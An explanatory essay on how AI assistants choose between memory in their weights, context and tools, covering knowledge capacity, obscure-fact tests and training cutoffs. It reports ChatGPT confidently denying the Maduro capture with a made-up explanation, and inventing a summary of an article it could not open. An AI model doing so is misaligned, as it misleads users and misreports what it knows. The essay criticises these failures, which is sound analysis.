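# How AI assistants choose between memory, context and tools when answering questions

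## Where an assistant's answer can come from

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini uses a large language model to answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. The model is a program trained on an enormous collection of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. The facts in an answer can come from what the model retained from that training, from text supplied to it with the question, or from an outside program such as a search engine. The choice of source often determines whether the answer is right, as it did in January 2026 when users asked several assistants about the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

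### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States struck Venezuela, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him out of the country. Donald Trump announced the operation on social media within hours (Fortune, 2026). That same day, an editor at Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture. Perplexity, which is built around web search, rejected the question's premise, said Maduro was president as of late 2025, and attributed contrary reports to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports both replies. Claude and Google's assistant got the news right, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking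 news*.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior". A model learns from text that ends at a cutoff date, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that Wired used.

The Tow Center did not accept this explanation. On 5 January its staff put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained ChatGPT's model in two days, so the training cutoff was presumably the same both times. The Tow Center therefore blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Live search takes computing power and keeps the user waiting, so the companies do not run one for every question. Automated routing systems decide when to search, using signals from the prompt and its setting, but the companies do not disclose how.

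One repeated question is weak evidence of inconsistency. Marcus tried the question himself a couple of hours after reading about the failure, could not reproduce it, and concluded that OpenAI had apparently patched it. On his account, the later correct answer reflects a repair, and the assistant would fail again at the next surprising news event. Neither explanation fully fits a test by Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, in which ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts but still treated the capture as speculation. A Perplexity spokesperson gave Wired another explanation, saying the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing on it.

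Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, but none of them involves retraining the model. The cutoff explains why the model's own knowledge was out of date, but not why ChatGPT answered from that knowledge when it could have used a search engine.

### Weights, context and tools

A model's **weights** are the numbers that it learns in training and keeps fixed while it answers. A large model has many billions of them. During training, the model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Over trillions of these predictions, the model picks up a great many facts, because it predicts the words after "The capital of Peru is" better if its weights somehow encode Lima. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes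 this knowledge in its teaching material as a side effect of learning to predict text. What a model can state from its weights alone is its memory, which researchers call parametric knowledge.

Only further training updates the weights. Using them adds little work, since the model has to run anyway and there is nothing to fetch. A fact may be missing, because the weights hold only some of what the model read. An answer may be stale, meaning it was true in the training data but no longer is. Or the model may confabulate, making up an answer that was never true. ChatGPT's denial in January seems to have combined staleness and confabulation. Its claim that Maduro was still in office was stale. Its explanation, that sensational headlines and social media had confused people, described nothing that had happened, and Marcus called it fabrication.

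The **context** is all the text that the model can refer to when it answers. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. The context includes the conversation and any documents the user pastes in, and it usually begins with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer puts at the start of every conversation. In Anthropic's illustration of a session with its coding assistant, the context already holds 4,200 tokens of system prompt, 680 tokens of notes from earlier sessions and 280 tokens about the user's computer before the user types anything. Anthropic calls those notes "auto memory", and other companies also market similar features as memory. These features load text into the context without changing the model's weights.

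Anyone who can write to the context can update it at once. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt for one of its models, includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. According to the notice, these events came after the model's training data ends, and Claude "knows about them only from this notice". A later model can learn such facts in training. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the system prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was the president of the United States, because the model would otherwise deny it. He also noticed that Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which has a later training cutoff.

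Text in the context costs money every time the model reads it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a context of a million tokens and costs $8 per million input tokens, so at that rate a question asked with a full context costs about $8. More text can also make the answer worse. Anthropic's engineers report that all models recall text less accurately as the context grows, though some decline more gradually than others. The context can also lack the necessary fact or contain a false one, and a model that reads a false fact faithfully will repeat the error.

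A **tool** is an outside program that the model can call, for instance web search, a database or a calculator. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a study of how models learn the quirks of their tools, sets out the mechanism:

1. The context holds a description of each available tool and of the arguments it takes.
2. The model writes a structured request that consists of a tool's name and the arguments for it.
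3. Software around the model runs the program and appends the result to the context.
4. The model goes on writing with the longer text before it, and may call another tool.

Information from a tool is as current as the database or web page it comes from, and whoever maintains that source updates it. Calling a tool adds a delay, the result takes up tokens, and there is often a fee. Willison (2025), in *Introducing web search on the Anthropic API*, gave the launch price as $10 per 1,000 searches.

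Tools may fail most often because the assistant doesn't call them, but calling one can also lead to a wrong answer. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a study of small models that divide a task among themselves, describes a case where the model had the correct value of an identifier in memory, a search returned a different one, and the wrong value went into the final calculation. In other cases, the search found nothing and the model replaced a correct answer with "insufficient information". Inventing an answer after an empty result is worse. In 2024, Nilay Patel, editor of The Verge, gave ChatGPT the address of one of his own articles and asked for a summary. The site blocked ChatGPT from opening the page, and ChatGPT invented the summary (Willison, 2024, *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*).

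Every tool result reaches the model as text in its context, so the three sources overlap. A search that returns twenty pages has all the problems of a long context, and OpenAI gives developers a setting that controls how much of the search results the model sees. The model's weights influence whether it calls a tool, at least where the developer leaves that decision to the model. They also influence how it reads the result and how far it trusts the result over its own memory. In Republic World's test, ChatGPT had the right reports in its context and still doubted them.

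### How training shapes the choice

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the text of web pages, books and code. The resulting model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training is all the training that comes after, and it makes the model behave as an assistant. Developers use three main methods, all of which change the model's weights.

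In fine-tuning on example answers, developers collect questions with the responses they want and train the model to predict those responses. An example can contain a plain answer, a search request in the right place, or an admission that the model does not know. In training on preference pairs, a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same question, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. This suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to write down, such as the right amount of hedging. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt can include several tool calls, so the model can learn when to search as well as what to answer.

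The weights therefore encode habits as well as facts, including abstention and calibration. Abstention is declining to commit to an answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right.

When Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it found the model more accurate overall than Claude Opus 4.8 but slightly more prone to false claims. It also found surprisingly many cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Correct answers and false claims can both increase when a model abstains less often. Suppose an older model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. If a newer model gets 62 right and 23 wrong, and abstains on 15, it gives 12 more correct answers but also three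 more false ones.

### Four questions

A model should answer a question like "At what temperature does water boil?" from memory, because the answer, 100 °C at sea level, does not change and will have appeared many times in its training data. A search would add nothing except a non-trivial cost. In a sample response about the mathematician Claude Shannon in Anthropic's documentation, a single search came with 6,039 input tokens, while the question alone would take a few dozen at most. Those tokens cost nearly five cents at the Fable 5.2 price, and the search adds another cent at the launch price. The context can still change the answer. If the user has mentioned cooking in La Paz, 3,600 metres up, the right figure is about 88 °C, which the model can work out without searching.

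If a user asks for today's exchange rate between the euro and the dollar, the assistant should call a tool, because any rate in its weights dates from before the cutoff but will still look plausible. OpenAI's web search can draw on a live financial feed for this. Without a tool, the assistant can follow the rule Anthropic gives Claude for current affairs, which is to offer the latest information from before the cutoff, say that it may be out of date, and point the user to web search.

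Suppose a user asks for the product of two 12-digit numbers. There are about 4 × 10²³ different pairs of such numbers, so neither training data nor the web can contain more than a tiny fraction of the answers. The product has to be calculated, and *OpaqueToolsBench* lists even addition among the tasks at which language models are often unreliable. A model that writes out the long multiplication in its context may well get the right answer, but a calculator is faster and always correct. A wrong guess can pass a quick check of its first and last digits, because a rough estimate gives the first digits of the product and the last digits of the two numbers give its last digit.

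A user might ask for the middle name of a private person whom hardly anyone has written about. The model's weights are unlikely to contain it. If the user has pasted in a document that gives the name, the assistant can read it there. If not, a search may find nothing, or may find somebody else with the same first name and surname. The model should then abstain rather than offer a common middle name, which would only occasionally be right. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes a rule that Claude should say it doesn't know, rather than guess, when it has no real basis for a name or a figure. That wording applies to only some chats. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes the version for some conversations with web search turned off, but not the versions for conversations with search.

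### The order of the work

The four answers above depend on a rule that a developer has to set first. Wired and the Tow Center disagreed because they had no shared rule. Wired considered an answer from before the cutoff normal for a language model, whereas the Tow Center called the failure a product defect because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search based on the question. Companies write such rules down. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) introduces the company's formal framework for how its models should behave, and an earlier version of that framework (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm of mistakes. A rule can also forbid an answer that the model would probably get right. For a child's dose of over-the-counter medicine, Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 to search for the product's label and, if it cannot find the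 label, not to give a number from memory.

The next step is to measure the model's knowledge, because the rule depends on it and it varies between models. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models use tools, includes an easy way to begin, which is to ask the model whether it needs a tool for a given question, whether it needs help, or whether it knows the answer, with a separate prompt for each. The model's responses to these prompts can be wrong, so developers also have to check them against its answers to the questions themselves.

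Once developers have the rule and the measurements, they can train the model with example answers, because they know which questions it should answer from memory, which call for a search, and which it should decline to answer. Training without the measurements risks teaching the model to search for what it already knows or to state things it doesn't know.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) tested most of the choice between memory, context and tools. The model receives a question and either answers directly or sends a query to a search tool over Wikipedia. If it searches, it must answer from the retrieved passages alone, or abstain when they are insufficient. The researchers gave the same search tool, prompts and settings to ordinary models and to models whose pretraining had suppressed the recall of facts, so that any difference would come from the models. They recorded tool calls and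 unsupported answers as well as accuracy. On easy questions, a model that always searches and one that never searches can be equally accurate, and only the number of tool calls distinguishes them.

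## How much knowledge fits in the weights

The weights can hold only a limited number of facts, and an assistant has to look up the rest. Researchers express this limit in bits per parameter, where a parameter is a single weight. A fact that could equally well have had any of n values takes log₂ n bits, so a fact with two equally likely values takes one bit and a fact with four takes two. If a university is known only to have opened at some point in a 500-year range, the exact year takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. A random nine-digit passport number takes about 30 bits. A fact that follows from other facts takes no additional bits, because the model can work it out.

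### Measuring capacity with made-up data

Capacity is hard to measure on a model trained on real text because nobody knows how many separate facts a large collection of web pages contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the city where that employer is based. They drew every value at random except the employer's city, which follows from the employer. The random values cannot be predicted, so a model has to store them. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and a random pronoun, one person's details come to just under 48 bits.

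Allen-Zhu and Li wrote the details out in English, with 50 sentence templates for each attribute, and trained models from scratch on these texts alone. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of parameters. Models of many sizes and shapes levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, the figure fell to about 1.

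Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data instead of facts. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token takes 11 bits and a sequence takes 704. If a model has memorised part of a sequence, it assigns higher probabilities to the right tokens, and a compression program can use those probabilities to encode the sequence in fewer bits. The total number of bits saved across the dataset is the amount the model has stored. This total grew as the researchers enlarged the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

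The two numbers measure different things. Morris and colleagues measured raw storage, which only requires a model to continue a string exactly as it appeared in training. Allen-Zhu and Li measured facts that a model can produce from a person's name, however the sentence is worded, and they report that it can also answer questions about such facts after fine-tuning. That is much closer to what users ask of an assistant, so 2 bits is the better figure for planning. Some of the gap may also come from differences in scale and training. Morris and colleagues used very small models, with at most about 20 million parameters.

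Both groups found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) examines the limit in one of the simplest possible networks, a d × d matrix of weights that has to match p inputs with their outputs. The network's accuracy depends on the ratio p log p / d². The numerator is roughly the information in the p matches and the denominator is the number of weights, so the limit is again a fixed amount of information per weight.

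Storing each weight more precisely adds little capacity. When Morris and colleagues went from 16 to 32 bits of precision, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of trained models to 8 bits without losing any knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Although they tried only one rounding method, a developer who shrinks a model to 4 bits to fit it on a phone should retest its knowledge, because results for the full version may no longer apply.

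### What seven billion parameters can hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters holds 14 billion bits, enough for 280 million facts of 50 bits each. Fifty bits is a generous size for a fact, since a whole biography in Allen-Zhu and Li's data takes slightly less. They estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. They assume that the 20.5 billion words in these sources contain, on average, less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which nobody has measured.

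A real model will hold far less, because real training text does not repeat every fact 1,000 times and much of it is not worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by mixing one part useful biographies with seven parts junk. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk reduced the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. If that carried over to the 7-billion-parameter model, it would hold 7 million 50-bit facts instead of 280 million.

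The loss is largely avoidable. Presenting each useful fact 1,000 times reduced it from a factor of 20 to 1.3. At 100 presentations, putting a special token in front of every useful text reduced it from a factor of 20 to 2. The model had no other indication of which texts were useful. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the head of a page, so developers may be able to get more knowledge into the same weights by labelling where each text came from.

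A model's weights can hold only a small fraction of its training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or around 7 terabytes of text. At their own, higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights can store 3.6 gigabytes, so the text is nearly 2,000 times larger than the model's capacity. When they trained models on real web text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and then increasingly stored patterns that many passages share. With enough training data, a model could complete passages from its training set hardly more often than passages it had never seen. Most web pages therefore leave no retrievable copy in the weights, though a fact that appears on many pages may still be stored.

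A model with spare capacity may still fail to absorb new facts. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to add 10,000 synthetic facts to Qwen3-1.7B, a trained model with 1.7 billion parameters, without changing the model's released file. The better of two related methods added 4,130 facts, or about 49,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model would have room for 3.4 billion bits. The bottleneck was training, which presented each fact only 24 times. Because the file could not be changed, which is an unusual constraint, the result is weak evidence of how well ordinary fine-tuning would have worked.

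### Testing real models with obscure questions

Synthetic data shows how much a model could store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests 201 commercial models with factual questions to find out what they actually store. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, assembled 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't derive by reasoning, such as when an institution opened or which field a little-known computer scientist works in, and divided them equally among seven tiers of obscurity.

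Each question's tier depends on which of six existing models can answer it. Tier 1 holds questions that the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, can answer. Tier 2 holds those that a 7-billion-parameter model can answer but the smallest cannot, and so on up to tier 7, which none of the six can answer. Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers who replicated the study, quote examples from the set, including the capital of Portugal (tier 1), the composer of the ballet *Giselle* (tier 2) and the founding year of National Pingtung University of Education in Taiwan (tier 4).

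Li then plotted scores against size for 93 open-weight models, whose sizes are public because anyone can download their weights. The models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and size alone accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91).

The straight line is partly a result of the test's design. Li sorted the questions by how large a model it takes to answer them and gave every tier equal weight, which makes scores likely to climb steadily with the logarithm of model size. However, Kandpal and colleagues (2023), whose work Li cites, had already found that accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of model size within BLOOM, a single family of models.

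More surprisingly, Li found no clear improvement over time in factual recall among models of the same size. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores on Li's questions rose by 0.13 percentage points a month at a fixed size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if factual recall had followed the trend that earlier researchers proposed for capability in general. By contrast, developers have become much better at getting reasoning ability out of small models. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month for models of the same size.

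Li's explanation is that developers can find a more compact form for a reasoning skill, because it is a general procedure, but an arbitrary fact takes the same number of bits however good the training is. This fits the capacity experiments well. It also suggests that a newer, smaller model that reasons as well as the large one it replaces will store fewer obscure facts and need search more often.

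The study is a preprint by a single author at a company, and its first version had serious faults. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although Li had written that it did not, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The faults mattered most when Li used commercial models' scores to estimate their undisclosed sizes. Correcting the faults lowered the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and dataset with AI agents in about four days, without any review, and that the method cannot yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

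His revised version, which supplies the figures above, uses a simpler score and drops most of the ambiguous questions. Its size estimates still have an error band of about threefold in either direction. The findings that matter for an assistant's memory are more reliable. Benjamin and Lawrence, who were looking for mistakes, reran the analysis of time in several ways and never found an improvement over time. The link between size and recall also held in every reasonable subset of models they tried.

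A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model's weights lack the knowledge. Li counts "I don't know" as a miss, so the scores understate the knowledge of models that have learned to abstain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. On tier 5, the older model abstained on 15% of the questions and the newer one on 85%. The higher abstention rate probably explains most of the difference in scores, although Li could not confirm that Sonnet 4's weights still contained the answers.

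### Why frequent facts survive and rare ones blur

Training favours facts that come up often, because it rewards the model for every token it predicts well. Suppose the weights have room for one more founding year, which takes 9 bits. Storing a year that appears 1,000 times in the training text can save 9,000 bits of prediction error, compared with 18 bits for a year that appears twice. Each appearance also adjusts the weights slightly towards the fact. Training on the text in between can partly undo this adjustment, but frequent repetition reinforces the fact before it fades.

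Rare facts tend to become imprecise before they disappear. A model that has kept five of the nine bits needed to identify a founding year has narrowed 500 candidate years to about 16, and any of those will sound right to a user. This may be why models so often make up founding years. In Li's test, models gave wrong answers to between 37% and 47% of questions about years, but to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals.

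Work from 2023 had already linked popularity to recall. Besides Kandpal and colleagues, Li cites Mallen and colleagues, who found that models were unreliable on less popular facts and that retrieval, which means fetching a text and putting it in the context, succeeded on facts the models failed to recall. Li's data refines this link, because a well-known subject can have little-known details. The table compares how often models recalled the name of something, such as a university, journal or bridge, with how often they recalled when it was founded. It measures prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the subject.

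| Wikipedia editions with an article | Name correct | Year correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge by name, but only a few give the year it opened. A model's recall of the year therefore depends on how often texts state it, and only a little on the bridge's fame. The top prominence row covers only 39 questions, so the drop in correct years from 53% to 47% may be noise, but the widening gap between recall of names and recall of years is large enough to take seriously.

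### Storing facts outside the weights

Developers can add storage without making every answer slower by using a mixture of experts, a design that divides most of a model's weights into blocks and uses only a few blocks for each token. Many large models are built this way. Allen-Zhu and Li found that an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much as a model of the same total size with 32 such blocks, although the latter used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Li likewise found that total size predicts recall better than the number of parameters in use. But the computer still has to hold all the weights in memory, and adding a fact still takes training.

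Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can memorise in its weights, whereas a model that uses a lookup tool can recall an unlimited number. The model with the tool only has to copy the subject of the question into a query and then copy the result into its answer, and that procedure is the same size whether the database holds a thousand facts or a billion. Storing a billion 50-bit facts in the weights takes 25 billion parameters at 2 bits each, while the same facts occupy about 6 gigabytes of disk, plus an index.

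The researchers also ran controlled experiments, in which models with the tool consistently did better than models that had to memorise. For pretrained models, teaching tool use and general rules worked better than fine-tuning on the facts. The ICLR conference has since listed the paper under a different title, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

*T1* (2025), a study of small models that use tools to verify answers, makes a similar argument about arithmetic. If a model has to judge whether a + b = c for numbers up to M, there are about M³ combinations, or a billion for M = 1,000. The amount the model must memorise grows in proportion to that number, but falls to zero if a tool does the sum. The argument is weaker for arithmetic than for facts, because a model can learn the rule for addition instead of memorising every sum, but it can't use a rule to work out the year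 a particular museum opened.

These proofs are about storage and don't account for the cost or delay of each lookup. A lookup works only if the database is correct and the query finds the right entry. Li had to rewrite one of his own questions, "In what year was Putnam founded?", because several places have that name. When a user leaves out such a detail, the model needs some knowledge of its own to notice the ambiguity and ask which Putnam the user means. It also needs facts to understand a question before it can decide what to look up.

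Researchers don't yet know how few facts a model can manage with. The models in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, whose pretraining suppressed the recall of facts, go furthest towards leaving facts to a search tool. Most developers will start with an ordinary model that already remembers many facts, and will have to decide when to rely on its memory.

### Which facts to expect from memory

An assistant can usually recall facts that many texts state explicitly alongside the subject's name, such as the capital of a country, the composer of a famous ballet or the boiling point of water. Even small models can recall many of these. Exact dates and figures are recalled less reliably than names, and details about small places, minor institutions and private individuals are the least likely to be recalled.

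A subject's fame is only a rough guide to whether a model knows a fact about it, and the kind of text in which the fact appears is often more useful to a developer. In Li's data, models knew the founding years of journals about 20 percentage points more often than the journals' prominence would predict, perhaps because bibliographies are full of journal names and dates. They knew the founding years of towns and other places 31 points less often than prominence would predict. Most mentions of a town concern its weather, sport or transport, and its founding date may appear only in the history section of one Wikipedia page.

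The pattern is similar for people. On average, models recognised computer scientists with fewer than 100 citations 7% of the time, and those with more than 10,000 citations only 59% of the time. They recognised researchers known for a widely used tool much more often than citation counts would suggest. Every model recognised Tri Dao, who has about 3,000 citations in Li's data but is known for the FlashAttention software. At similar citation counts, models recognised researchers with distinctive names 45% of the time, but those with common East Asian names only 23% of the time. This comparison is approximate because some of the citation counts belonged to a different person with the same name.

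Reasoning does not make up for a fact missing from a model's weights. Li compared 30 models with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning raised scores by 2.3 points on average, mostly on moderately obscure questions, and made no difference on the most obscure ones. It can help a model retrieve a fact it has only partly learned, but it is not a reliable substitute for search.

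These patterns help a developer guess which questions need a tool, but not whether a well-remembered fact is still true. The name of Venezuela's president probably appeared in ChatGPT's training data more often than almost any other fact about the country, but it could still be out of date.

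## How knowledge in the weights goes out of date

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so its knowledge goes out of date as presidents, prices and football managers change. Developers usually publish a date for the end of the training data, called the stated cutoff. A model's knowledge of a particular subject often ends earlier, at what researchers call the effective cutoff. An assistant that relies on the stated cutoff will treat some of its knowledge as more current than it is.

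### Stated cutoffs

Some developers publish more than one date per model. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1*, for a model released on 1 September 2026, gives June 2026 as the end of both the training data and the model's "reliable knowledge". The two dates differ for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Its training data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, but Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *FinCutBench* that Anthropic describes its knowledge as reliable only up to February 2025. A developer who copies the later date into an assistant's instructions overstates its reliable knowledge by five months. OpenAI also lists a date for each model and tells developers to add web search or file search for anything more recent.

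*FinCutBench* checks such dates against what models know about finance. It contains 200 multiple-choice questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026, about things that became public that month, such as an interest-rate decision. Li and colleagues plot the models' monthly accuracy without tools and fit a line that runs level, slopes down and levels off again. They take the first month at the bottom of the slope as the point where the model's knowledge has run out.

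| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Financial knowledge runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

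Claude Haiku 5.5's date matches its stated cutoff, but its accuracy starts to fall eight months earlier, in October 2025. The model is therefore already less likely to answer a question about March 2026 correctly, even though that month is within the stated range. Google also gives an earlier cutoff of January 2025 for some of Gemini 3.8 Flash's subjects. The two OpenAI models can answer some questions about events after their stated cutoffs, perhaps because post-training added later text. The date for GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain than the date for GPT-6 Astra. When the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled questions, Sol's date ranged from March to June, while Astra's stayed at June.

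By this measure, the five models were between one and eight months out of date on the day of release, and they become more outdated while they remain in service. Anthropic will not retire Claude Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, when its newest knowledge will be at least 14 months old.

### Why the effective cutoff comes earlier

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" in *Dated Data*. They collected monthly versions of the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well various models predicted each version. A model predicts text better if it saw that text, or something very like it, in training, so the month whose versions it predicts best is its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

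The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model best predicted versions from around mid-2019. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data, which is public. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it were versions from before 2023. Most of them came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use heavily. New releases of Common Crawl contain a lot of old text.

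Developers run programs that delete duplicates, but these programs miss many near-copies. Two versions of a page that differ only in spacing or citation numbers may both survive. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excludes wikipedia.org but still contains Wikipedia articles, because other sites republish them. If a dataset contains ten old copies of a page and one new copy, training rewards the old facts ten times as often.

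Developers can give a model a later effective cutoff by repeating recent text in its training data. The Pile, an older dataset, includes its newest copy of Wikipedia, from March 2020, three times by design. Models trained on it best predicted Wikipedia versions from that same month, while models trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

Even a dataset without old copies would contain relatively little about its final months, because people go on writing about an event for years. By June 2026, a football manager appointed in May has appeared in only a few weeks of news, while the previous manager appears in several seasons of match reports. Claude Haiku 5.5's gradual decline is consistent with this, though Anthropic's choice of training text could have the same effect.

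Newer measurements show how much a model's estimated knowledge cutoff depends on the method. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered before the event, such as the date of an actor's death, to find sudden drops in the quality of their answers. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses grammar instead. It gives models the words "In 2019 there", replacing 2019 with various years, and records the first year for which the next word is more likely to be "is", "are" or "will" than "was" or "were". Across 13 models, that year was on average within 10 months of the end of the training data.

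Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a stated cutoff of December 2023. The news questions gave a cutoff of March 2023, and the grammar test gave 2022. When van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test on this model, they got May 2019. They count the 55-month gap from the stated cutoff as an error because they wanted to find the end of the training data. Cheng and colleagues designed the test to find which version of a page dominates the weights, and for that purpose a large gap may be a real finding. But the model knows news from as late as 2023, so its knowledge extends past the Wikipedia date. Dated news questions are the most relevant of the three tests for an assistant that answers questions about current events.

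News questions can also mislead about when a model's knowledge ends. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a declared cutoff of July 2024, according to Pęzik and colleagues, but its answers were much worse on news from after September 2023. They also found that many models decline in two steps, which they attribute to separate phases of training. Claude Sonnet 4's performance, for instance, drops in February 2023 and again in December 2024. However, at least eleven models from nine developers show a drop in the same fortnight of February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have ended a phase of training at the same time, so the cause may be a change in the questions or in a source of web text that all nine use.

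Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't work well. Gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, nearly three years before its declared date, and xAI's Grok 4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year before its real cutoff. The developer therefore has to supply the date, preferably after testing it on the subjects users ask about.

### How long a fact stays true

The right answer to "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" stays the same while one person holds the office and changes when a successor takes over. The weights contain the answer as of the effective cutoff, but the user wants the answer as of today.

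The simplest model of the risk assumes that office holders leave at a constant rate. If that rate is λ per year, a fact that was true at one moment is still true τ years later with probability exp(−λτ). *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) uses this formula. If office holders stay for four years on average, λ is 1/4, and a name that the assistant learned 18 months ago is still right with probability exp(−1.5/4), or about 0.69.

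If the model's effective cutoff for the office is a year before its stated cutoff, the name is 2.5 years old and the probability that it is still right falls to 0.54. The risk of error grows when an answer combines several such facts. With three independent offices and names 18 months old, the chance that all three are right is 0.32.

A constant rate means that somebody who has served for ten years is no more likely to leave tomorrow than somebody who started last week. This assumption is tolerable for football managers but poor for presidents with fixed terms. Suppose every president serves exactly four years. A president who took office a month before the cutoff is certain to be in office 18 months after it, while one who had already served three years is certain to have left. The probability of still being in office, averaged over all possible starting dates, is 2.5/4, or about 0.63. This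 is close to the 0.69 from the constant rate, but neither figure is right for either president. Four years after the cutoff, the constant rate still gives a probability of 0.37, while the fixed term gives zero. For such offices, the date of the next handover is far more useful than an average, although a coup, a death or a capture like Maduro's can end a term early.

Averages also mislead when they mix stable and unstable offices. If half the offices change hands once a year on average and the other half once every seven years, the overall average is again four years. But after 18 months only about 52% of the names are still right, because most holders of the unstable offices have been replaced. A developer should therefore estimate the rate separately for each kind of fact. Offices can also change hands together. One election may replace a whole cabinet, so the figure of 0.32 for three independent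 offices does not apply to three ministers in the same government.

Even an answer based on an up-to-date search can go out of date after the assistant gives it. Merimi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks at 13:05 for a restaurant for 20:30. The assistant uses current information to pick a suitable one, but a power cut closes it that evening.

A question about a president suggests that the answer may have changed, but many other questions whose answers change give no such hint. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. That level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, but the model cited an old American standard with a higher threshold and expressed no doubt.

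### Detecting stale answers inside the model

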